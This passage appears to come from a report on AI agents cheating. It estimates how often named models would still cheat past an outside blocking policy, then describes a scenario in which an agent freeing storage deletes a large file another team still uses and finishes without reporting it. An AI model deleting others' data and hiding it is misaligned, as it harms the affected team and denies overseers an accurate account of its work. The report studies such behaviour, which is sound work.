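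If an outside policy stopped 79 percent of cheats regardless of the model, Gemini 3.8 Flash would still succeed in cheating in about 13 percent of runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in about 0.2 percent. The real figures would depend on the kind of cheating, and permissions do little against some kinds. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The job required permission to delete files, so the outcome depended on which file the model chose.
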